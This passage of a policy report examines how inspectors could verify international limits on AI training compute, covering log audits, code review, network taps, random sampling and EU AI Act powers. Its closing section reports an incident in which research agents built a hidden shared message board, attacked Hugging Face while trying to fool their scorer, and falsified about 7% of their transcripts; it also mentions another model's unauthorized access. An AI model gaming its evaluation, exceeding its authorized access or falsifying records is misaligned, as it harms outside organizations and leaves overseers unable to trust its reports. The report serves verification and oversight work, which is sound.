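A successful match shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run declared at 10²⁵. An operator that claimed to repeat calculations but didn't could use the other 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else.

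Re-running requires the developer's code, data and weights. In principle no person has to see them, because the work can be done in a secure evaluation environment, an isolated computer that both sides trust and that releases only an agreed answer. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought re-running needed one to five years of development and called mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Until such a computer exists, re-running exposes about as much as handing over the code, so it should be reserved for cases of suspicion. With such a computer, it could become a random routine check, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty. In either case, the developer has to save the intermediate weights during the original run, before anyone knows whether suspicion will arise.

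### Interviews and training data

In an interview, an inspector asks engineers what they worked on and compares the answers with the logs. This could uncover a hidden run or a false label. It needs no new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that it depends on whether people involved in a violation can lie undetected. Engineers also know their employer's methods and plans, so a skilled questioner could learn much more than whether the company is complying.

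Interviews work worse if inspectors hold them only after a tip, because the laboratory would know that someone had talked and could coach the others. Short interviews with a fixed list of questions should therefore be routine, while open-ended questioning about a particular run should require suspicion. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This would protect secrets, but few engineers would report their own government in front of its officials.

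Sampling training data means reading some of the text, images or other records that a model learned from. It can reveal forbidden material, such as biological sequence data, an example Baker and colleagues use. The sample could also expose personal information, licensed material and the developer's choice of sources. Sampling is also likely to miss rare records. If one record in 100,000 were forbidden, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one. An automated search of the whole collection in a secure evaluation environment would find more forbidden records while showing inspectors less of the developer's data.

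Under an agreement that limits only computation, inspectors would seldom need to read training data. They might want a sample if they suspected that the developer had declared fake data and trained on something else. This purpose is narrow enough that sampling could be reserved for cases of suspicion, provided the developer had filed a commitment to the data earlier.

### Why code review can't show which code ran

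Code review can show whether a program trains a model or runs a finished one, and whether it uses a forbidden method. But it can also expose a laboratory's most valuable ideas. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures, model weights and designs would be kept as secret as the locations of nuclear weapons.

Yet the code doesn't record what a computer did with it. A developer could show inspectors a harmless program and run another. It could also show them the real program and still hide a violation, because the size of a training run depends largely on a few numbers in a settings file. Scher and colleagues estimate that a week of training on 16 H100 chips takes about 10²² FLOP. Much the same code, with different settings, could run on 8,000 chips for three months and use more than a thousand times as much computation.

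Inspectors need evidence that the code they review is the code that ran on the chips. This could be a commitment that the developer filed when the run began, a successful re-run, or a record from a secure chip of which program it loaded. Without such evidence, a code review exposes real secrets even though inspectors may be reviewing the wrong program.

Scher and Thiergart suggest another arrangement that resembles a suspicion-triggered tier. Inspectors read the code of a permitted workload while measuring the power use and network traffic of the chips running it. Afterward, they monitor only power use and traffic, and reread the code if these depart from the original pattern. Without the initial code inspection, a violator might disguise a training run by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%.

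Inspectors read code less often under this method, but they still read it at the start and after every major change the operator makes, whether or not they suspect anything. A frontier laboratory changes its software constantly, so the method would suit a data center that runs the same few finished models much better than one used for research.

### Testing a model and copying it

Inspectors can test a model through an interface by sending it questions and reading its answers, as a customer would. For a model already on sale, such testing exposes almost nothing confidential, so it can be routine. If the model performs much better than its declared training run would suggest, inspectors have a reason to ask more. But the tests, like an examination of the finished weights, can't measure how much computation went into the model.

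Baker and colleagues point out further limits of testing public products. A developer may keep a stronger model for internal use only. The developer may also recognize the inspectors' questions and answer them with a different model. Nor do the tests show how the developer trained the model.

Closer tests require access to the weights, but inspectors don't have to take a copy. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) distinguish four levels of access. At the first level, an evaluator sees only questions and answers. At the second, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal signals. At the third, which they call "de facto white-box", the evaluator can run any test on the model without copying its weights. The evaluator has full access only at the fourth level.

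Giving inspectors a copy of the model could not be undone. Anyone with the copy could use the model anywhere, remove its safeguards or train it further, without repeating the months of computation that produced it. If inspectors instead test the model on the developer's computers, the developer can watch what leaves the building and stop the test if the inspectors break the rules.

Copying a model lets inspectors test it on a computer they control, so the developer can't tamper with the results. A secure evaluation environment would provide most of that advantage without giving inspectors the model. To check that the developer supplied the right model, inspectors could compare a cryptographic commitment to its weights with one filed after training. Copying therefore has little reason to be in either tier. Testing the weights in place belongs in the suspicion-triggered tier, because it can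 still reveal how an unreleased model works.

| Measure | Violation it can show | What it exposes | If used only after suspicion | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip count at a declared site | Missing or extra chips | Size, layout and equipment | Works unless chips have moved | Routine and random |
| Visit to an undeclared site | Hidden chips | Anything else in the building | Works if inspectors arrive quickly | Suspicion-triggered |
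| Summary usage report | Totals that don't fit the chips or power | Capacity and activity | Operator can invent suitable figures | Routine |
| Detailed log audit | A large run split up or mislabeled | Customers and research plans | Works if the operator filed commitments | Record routinely, read on suspicion |
| Staff interview | Hidden runs and false labels | Methods and plans | Staff may have been coached | Fixed questions routine, open questions on suspicion |
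| Training-data sample | Forbidden or falsely declared data | Sources and personal information | Works if the operator filed commitments | Suspicion-triggered |
| Partial re-run | A false record of a run | Code, data and weights, unless the computer is secure | Works if the developer saved intermediate weights | Suspicion-triggered now, routine with a secure computer |
| Code review | Forbidden methods or disguised training | The developer's best ideas | Needs a record of which code ran | Suspicion-triggered |
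| Model test through an interface | Unexpected abilities | Little, if the model is public | Works if the model is still available | Routine |
| Test of weights in place | Hidden abilities or a substituted model | Some of the model's inner workings | Needs an earlier commitment to the weights | Suspicion-triggered |
| Copy of weights | Little that a test in place would miss | The entire model | Works, but the exposure is permanent | Neither |

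### How the main proposals use intrusive access

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors and cameras in a data center can do some of what tamper-proof chips might do later, and people can review code now instead of waiting for chips that can classify the work they run. The technical claim is persuasive, but they assume a worldwide political commitment comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. With less commitment, governments would probably refuse such constant access, and access triggered by suspicion might be the most they would accept.

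The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on routine monitoring instead of challenge inspections. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring, and officials could examine the training data of permitted runs above 10²² FLOP. Challenge inspections would mainly be used to find anything outside this system. Each country would face at most 20 a year, and each inspection would need the unanimous approval of a council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, which an accused state cannot do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

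The draft has another remedy that reveals no code. If inspectors can't establish that chips are doing permitted work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. A government might prefer this to letting inspectors into a secret military project. Switching the chips off would stop a violation in progress, but wouldn't reveal whether the operator had already finished a forbidden run.

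Baker and colleagues rely less on any one kind of access. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programs
- staff interviews
- national intelligence

The three technical layers would check secret records without showing them to people, but Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps that could begin with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. The next steps would be a narrow use of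 more intrusive measures, and then a temporary shutdown of some chips or partial penalties. This series is similar to a suspicion-triggered tier, except that access widens gradually instead of all at once.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more optimistic about technology. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread a training run over many small data centers and that treaties may have to cover even intelligence agencies' uses of AI. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One approach would be to put special verification hardware in data centers and build a shared data center that both sides have checked. If that succeeded, re-running and many other checks could become routine, so the suspicion-triggered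 tier would matter most in the years before then.

Wasil and colleagues treat periodic inspections, continuous monitoring and short-notice challenge inspections as options that an agreement could combine. Their model for routine visits is New START, an American-Russian nuclear treaty that allowed 18 tightly structured inspections a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) pairs usage logs, audits and automatic reports from chips with challenge inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding a computing limit. Neither proposal specifies whether challenge inspectors could read code that routine inspectors couldn't, the question that would most worry a developer.

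### The case for random intrusive checks

Some intrusive checks might work better if they were random and routine. A company the secretariat picked at random would have no reason to feel accused, and a violator could not count on escaping inspection by avoiding suspicion. Inspectors would also get regular practice, unlike chemical inspectors, who for decades have only rehearsed challenge inspections.

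*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that deep access should become a normal part of business. Independent auditors would not need to suspect anything to examine model internals, training processes, the use of computing power and internal records, or to interview staff. They would combine periodic audits with continuous automated checks and with reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

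The paper ranks audits by four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest for the leading companies in the near term. A treaty between rivals would need auditors to be able to rule out significant deception, which only the highest level would allow. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A company can also choose an auditor it trusts and sue if the auditor leaks its secrets, but a government has no comparable remedy once a rival has learned a secret training method.

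The frequency of random checks also matters. If an agreement covers 200 data centers and allows 20 random code reviews a year, each honest operator would have to open its code about once a decade. If the secretariat instead reviewed code only after a gap of three standard errors, the one false alarm a year estimated earlier would expose each data center about once every 200 years.

Random reviews would still be worth the exposure if the alarms missed nearly everything. With 20 reviews a year, a violator at one data center has a 10% chance of being selected, so even perfect random reviews would catch more violations than the alarms only if the alarms caught fewer than one in ten. Random reviews would also give little early warning. During a 90-day forbidden training run, inspectors would make about five random reviews and have a 2.5% chance of choosing the right site.

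The case for random checks is much stronger when each one exposes little. Inspectors can sample hundreds of serial numbers in a single visit, and with a secure computer they could re-run dozens of short intervals without reading any code. Avellar and Grunewald propose another random check, in which authorities ask a buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip. A buyer that had secretly resold the chip could not comply, while an honest buyer would only be without it temporarily.

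Random checks can also make the suspicion-triggered tier easier to use. If the secretariat already audited a few randomly chosen logs each year, it could add an audit prompted by a tip without revealing to the operator that anyone had accused it. The secretariat would have to keep the reason for each selection secret, and the other parties would need some way to confirm that most of the selections were random.

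## Managed access to data centers and AI developers

Inspectors can tell from a detailed training log whether a forbidden run took place, but the log also contains customers' names and research plans. The managed access measures that protect secrets at chemical sites have rough counterparts for AI. In the table, a workload is any piece of computing work, from answering one customer's question to running one stage of training.

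| At a chemical site | At a data center or AI developer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shroud equipment | Cover racks and screens | A cover could hide an unmonitored cable |
| Remove papers and log off computers | Keep records on an isolated computer on the site | The operator may supply false or partial records |
| Blind the chemical analysis | Release a yes or no instead of the data | Many answers together can reveal a secret |
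| Let inspectors pick buildings at random | Let inspectors pick workloads at random | Unrecorded work never comes up |
| Admit only individual inspectors | Use small mixed teams whose members watch one another | One disloyal member could still carry a secret out |

Covers are probably the least useful of these. They hide the layout of a server hall, but a developer's most valuable secrets are in its data, which visitors can't see by looking at a rack. Inspectors also need to trace every cable that leaves a group of chips, so an operator that covers its racks should leave the cables exposed.

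### Yes-or-no answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a digital version of the blinding software. Its auditor is a language model that reads private files inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents secret from the computer's owner. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a limit on the number of questions keeps the total disclosure to about 80 bits per session.

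Eighty bits is about ten letters of text, far too little to copy out a program. But the limit caps only the amount of information that leaves, not its value. If each question has four possible answers, a reply carries at most two bits, so 80 bits would allow at least 40 questions. A rival's engineers could learn a lot about a training method from 40 well-chosen questions, so the two sides have to agree on which questions can be asked as well as how many.

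A prototype, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, builds that agreement into the procedure. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the exact program and the output, which can be a single bit. Neither can change the plan without the other's signature. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real hardware, but its developers warn that the United States and China would have to consider its hardware and software vulnerabilities much more carefully.

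Companies already limit disclosure in similar ways for their own purposes. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, an automated safety review that releases only predefined signals. Inspectors may also need to protect secrets, because a developer that sees their test questions can prepare for them. In a 2026 pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see an outside evaluator's test prompts.

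A yes-or-no answer is only as reliable as the records it is based on, because an operator could give the program a false log and get a result that shows no violation.

### A record that the verifier can't read

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to make false logs detectable. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it on June 23 as a working paper, partly to invite corrections. He assumes the hardest case, in which two rival governments have the best hackers in the world and the full cooperation of their companies. He wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centers within months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

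In this design, the operator's chips sit inside a guarded perimeter that data can cross only on monitored cables. A network tap on each cable copies the passing traffic and computes a hash, which is a cryptographic commitment to that traffic. The verifier, which could be the other government or a treaty's secretariat, receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic on site. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator must put the matching traffic into a secure evaluation environment, which releases only an agreed verdict.

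The same equipment could serve both tiers of an agreement, routine random checks and suspicion-triggered inspections. For example, a tip from an engineer could justify checking one week's records for one group of chips. The verifier could also recheck old records with newer software, so a cheating operator would have to guess what future software might detect.

### One request, from recording to verdict

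Suppose a customer asks a model in a monitored data center to summarize a contract. The request arrives and the summary leaves over the same fiber-optic cable. The tap computes a hash for each small batch of traffic, without identifying that the traffic contains a contract or where the contract begins.

The operator has to make sure that the verifier's tap sends out only hashes. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap emits, which the operator compares with hashes it computes from its own copy of the traffic. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of its light, so the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back into fresh light, and changes the timing. The verifier's device gets a copy of the result to confirm that the operator passed the hashes on unchanged.

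The operator then stores the traffic and adds an entry to its manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request.

Two months later, the verifier's random draw includes a hash from this request. The verifier sends the challenge into the evaluation environment over a one-way link. The operator supplies the contract, the summary, the manifest entry and anything else needed to repeat the computation exactly, such as the weights, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together.

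The environment contains at least three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reruns the request. The fast chips that do this may be compromised. To keep them from faking a match, a simpler device gives them the contract but withholds the recorded summary. Each cluster also checks whether the work broke a rule, for example by using an unapproved model.

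If the clusters agree, the environment releases the verdict to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the verifier may learn only that the challenged hashes passed.

An operator fails the check outright if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different summary, the operator may have lied about the workload, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, the environment releases no verdict and the parties have to investigate, though Cankaya doesn't specify how.

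His example is a customer request, whereas Daley's treaty is about training runs, but the design can still help find hidden training. A perimeter for customer requests can be as small as a few hundred chips, and 300 H100s would perform only about 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A larger hidden run would have to send a lot of data through the taps between perimeters, and the operator couldn't explain that traffic by repeating customer requests. Declared training runs are harder to check because they need either one perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its very fast internal networks, and engineers are still working out whether such taps are practical.

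### What exists so far

As of June 2026, the full system existed only on paper, but engineers had built or tested versions of several parts.

| Part | Built or tested | Only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, including 60 devices that record stock exchange traffic in Frankfurt | A tap whose hashes two rivals can both check |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A reprogrammed network switch at Rice University | A version wired permanently into a simple chip |
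| Repeating a computation exactly | Software that imitates several types of Nvidia chip | A version fast enough for regular use |
| Evaluation environment | Simple devices that check nuclear warheads and give a yes or no | Clusters that check one another's verdicts on AI workloads |
| Blocking radio and power-line signals | Expensive shielded rooms for secret work | Shielding cheap enough for a whole data center |

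Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify the tap in detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so when a verifier repeats an honest operator's computation, the results might not match. This could have made the design unworkable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that software can reproduce the rounding exactly without the original type of chip, provided the operator records the right details and avoids certain operations whose order can vary.

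Few people are working on the rest. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and think tanks. He writes that technical demonstrations are still at an early stage and short of money and talent.

### What 300 random samples can show

If a share p of the recorded workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

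P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of workloads violate the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95.1% chance of including at least one violation. A sample of 100 would have only a 63% chance. If 0.1% of workloads were violations, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples to find one with the same confidence.

The total number of workloads hardly affects the chance of detecting a violation. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Three hundred samples would cover about one request in 57 million, but the chance of detection would be the same as at a much smaller company. That chance also rises quickly with repeated checks. An operator that broke the rules in 1% of its workloads and faced 300 perfect checks every day would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection for a week.

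Checks may miss some violations, however, so *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes random audits of commercial AI services, multiplies p by the chance that a check recognizes a violation. If checks miss half of violations, the verifier needs about 600 samples instead of 300. If an operator cheats on 10% of requests and checks recognize only 1% of violations, the verifier needs about 3,000.

Whether the verifier samples jobs or computing time matters too. A forbidden training run might occupy 8,000 of a company's 100,000 chips and still be a single job among millions. A random sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly miss it. If the verifier instead picked random hours on random chips, each sample would have an 8% chance of landing on the forbidden run, and 36 samples would give a 95% chance of finding it.

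All of this assumes the record is complete. If the operator does forbidden work where no tap records it, p is zero in the record and no number of samples will find that work. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) points out that, for digital records in general, a match between data and a commitment can't prove that the data are complete. So the verifier still has to compare the recorded work with the chip inventory, as Daley's secretariat would, and the operator has to show that any chips the recorded work doesn't account for were idle.

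### Preserving evidence before anyone asks for it

An undeclared chemical site may have 120 hours between the minimum notice and the inspectors' entry, but an AI operator could delete its logs within minutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty shortens the notice to 24 hours, which would help inspectors find the chips but would still leave the operator time to delete the logs.

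Commitments made in advance solve most of this problem. The verifier already has the hashes, so it can detect whether the operator has deleted or replaced the traffic. The operator therefore gains little from five days' notice instead of one hour.

Deleting records could still keep inspectors from learning what the chips did. An operator that had completed a forbidden run might rather admit losing its records than reveal the run. The agreement should treat the unexplained loss of a large set of records as a serious violation in itself, with some allowance for failed disks and other innocent causes. The IAEA's Board treated North Korea's refusal of access in much the same way.

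The agreement also has to specify how long operators keep the traffic. Cankaya mentions an American rule, withdrawn in May 2026, that called for civilian agencies with the most advanced logging to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. Under a rule like that, an AI operator could lawfully delete the evidence two days before inspectors on the chemical treaty's slowest schedule entered the site. Since a training run can last 90 days and a tip may come months later, a year seems a reasonable minimum.

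Storing a year of traffic could take more than 620 petabytes. Models produce text in word fragments called tokens, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token leaves the data center in about 200 bytes of packaging. If the 17 billion daily requests each produced 500 tokens, the packaging alone would fill about 1.7 petabytes a day. The operator could save most of that space by keeping only what it needs to reproduce the traffic exactly.

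Recording should ideally begin before a new data center switches on its chips, so that no early weeks are missing if suspicion arises later.

### Filterability

Daley requires "filterability", which means that monitoring reveals compliance and little else, and that the inspected state can verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise to ignore other information isn't enough. Before the agreement took effect, a technical body would specify what each monitoring method can reveal, and test how much information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data.

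Cankaya's design meets part of this requirement because the operator gets a copy of everything that leaves the taps and the evaluation environment. The design doesn't limit what the verifier can infer from the verdicts or how long the verifier may keep them.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) shows what a specification of leaks could look like. It describes a system for proving that a commercial AI service ran a model correctly, and lists what the proofs and the service still reveal, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of the answer and the dates of model updates. The designers deliberately kept a running count of all requests out of the system, since it could have shown outsiders how busy the service was.

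Daley also cites research on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a method for measuring and reducing leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He considers this a start, but not evidence that filterability would hold across a whole agreement with a hostile state. That caution seems right, since such a state could combine the answers from many tasks with what its spies already know.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when combined. If the verifier may ask whether a laboratory's largest training run exceeded any size the verifier chooses, ten answers can narrow the run's size to one of 1,024 ranges. The parties could prevent this by allowing the verifier to ask only whether the run exceeded the treaty's threshold.

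Other inferences are harder to prevent. Daley points out that routine reports may show over time how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from answers that its rival has stored.

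Releasing answers only once a quarter would hide when experiments took place, but a forbidden 90-day run could finish before the other side heard about it. It might be better to report routine results quarterly and failed checks immediately. If no report arrived between quarterly releases, the other side would learn only that no check had failed.

Technical failures can also leak information. The verifier could program its cluster to disagree with the others, and the missing verdict would give the verifier one bit about what the cluster had read. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

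### Hardware that neither side trusts

The two yes-or-no systems described earlier rely on trusted execution environments, so their security depends on the company that made the processor. That may be acceptable to a laboratory and a private auditor, but probably not to rival governments, because either could suspect the other of tampering with the chips. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

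He answers by requiring joint trust only in simple parts, such as glass splitters, which both sides can examine under a microscope. This is persuasive for the taps, because they emit only short hashes and the operator can check every one.

It is less persuasive for the evaluation environment, where computers that the verifier controls would handle the operator's actual weights and customer data. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. The environment might fit in three server racks, so guards could watch it closely. But if every data center had its own, there would be many more places where something could go wrong. If several data centers shared one, their secrets would have to leave the site.

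Cryptography might eventually remove the need for the environment. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. In one test, a single graphics chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion learned numbers. At that speed, three chips could prove 300 requests a day. By Cankaya's extrapolation, a model 100 times larger would need about 28 chips, which is very few for a large data center. However, nobody has yet found a practical way to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

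The physical equipment needs guards in any case, and a government could try to bribe or threaten them. Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. Past treaties offer some support for international teams. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that international bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge procedures in its collection of arms control agreements, but only 21% of all the verification mechanisms. In an agreement between two countries, each would probably want some of its own people on the team as well.

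### Work outside the record

Taps at the edge of a data center are meant to stop the results of forbidden work from getting out unnoticed, though they don't stop the work itself. Cankaya doesn't think engineers can block every hidden channel, such as faint radio signals, but he thinks they can keep the combined data rate of these channels below a few thousand bits per second.

That would protect against some violations but not others. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each would take about 25 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text per second, so someone outside could still use a hidden model to answer questions.

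Power meters are a weaker backup than they seem. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips and calculated how much hidden computation an operator could fit under a given power reading. In the worst case, the hidden computation could reach 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading ruled out nothing. Even when they made the hidden work use the same energy as the declared work, at least 41% of capacity could go undetected. The energy account earlier in this report allowed for honest errors, but not for an operator trying to fool the meter.

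The figure fell to 5.9% when Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier every advantage they considered, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the same conditions. That is a good reason to combine power readings with Cankaya's recomputation. But if the result holds for newer chips, 5.9% of a 100,000-chip data center would still allow about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, twice a threshold of 10²⁵.

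Undeclared data centers are a bigger gap, because they would have no taps. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its facilities, outsiders can't rule out sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Even the smallest such site could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors who reached it would have no earlier commitments to compare with its logs, so they might never establish what the chips had computed. An agreement should therefore make it a violation to have that many undeclared chips, which inspectors can prove by counting them.

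## Laws and inquiries that already open AI systems on suspicion

AI inspections between states remain proposals, but some regulators can already demand access to AI models in their own markets. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots. Articles 90 to 93 give the regulator a series of increasingly intrusive powers over the developers of these models.

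### Four steps in the EU AI Act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules with advice from a panel of independent scientists. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons for the alert, but it can't issue orders.

The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation to request information from a developer. It can ask for the documents that the Act already requires the developer to draw up, and for anything else needed to assess compliance (text reproduced in Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

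An evaluation, in which officials or outside experts examine the model itself, needs stronger grounds. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows one if the information from the earlier requests is not enough to assess compliance. This resembles the IAEA's ground for a special inspection. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. That wording lets it act without an alert. The Act as adopted presumes that a model falls into the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

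| Step | Grounds | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert, Article 90 | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | Consider using the powers below |
| Information request, Article 91 | It needs the information to assess compliance | Obtain documents and answers |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | The answers are insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risk | Test the model and examine its source code |
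| Measures, Article 93 | Compliance requires them, or an evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and specify the fines for refusing. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, much as a government can ask for clarification before it requests a challenge inspection.

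The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. Access can extend to the weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can see, but it must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which helps keep their tests secret.

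Outside experts must be independent of the developer, keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one. If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. A limited number of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted case file, which may contain other companies' secrets, but they may not share those secrets with the developer.

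Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can also be fined for giving misleading information or refusing access, even if the Commission has not proved the violation it was looking for. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

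### What the Commission has done so far

The enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the implementing regulation on August 10. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act that summer, but the Commission's consolidated text of July 27 shows no changes to Article 92.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

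Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. It has apparently not yet ordered an evaluation under Article 92.

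Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that a dangerous model still in testing might escape the rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

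About 95% of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The Act would be harder to apply to an incident that involved only the research model. An agreement like Daley's should therefore give inspectors rights from the start of training, because a forbidden run may never lead to a product.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

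Those percentages come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had called for independent investigations of such incidents. It reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, about two weeks after the attack ended. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agreement did not rest on any legal power to compel OpenAI.

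Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They published their report on August 26. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including how training produced the behavior, could take weeks or months.

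The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board during a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unknowingly received impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work. Agents often recognized that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them.

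By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so the team could not run it.

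OpenAI's first selections of transcripts, about 285 in total, were badly incomplete. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Many were missing. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, METR traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. If the set had covered only 95% of messages, a result that good would have had less than a 4% chance of occurring.

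OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the report gives no indication that it hid the missing ones. But investigators who accepted that selection would have missed most of the activity. The investigators found the gap only because they could compare the transcripts with a second set of records, the messages. Treaty inspectors could use network records in the same way.

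Agents had also falsified about 7% of the transcripts, making them show one command or result when something else had happened. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick but could not rule out better-hidden ones. A cryptographic commitment would not have exposed entries that were false from the start. Agents would find it harder to falsify records made by equipment outside their reach, such as Cankaya's proposed network taps.

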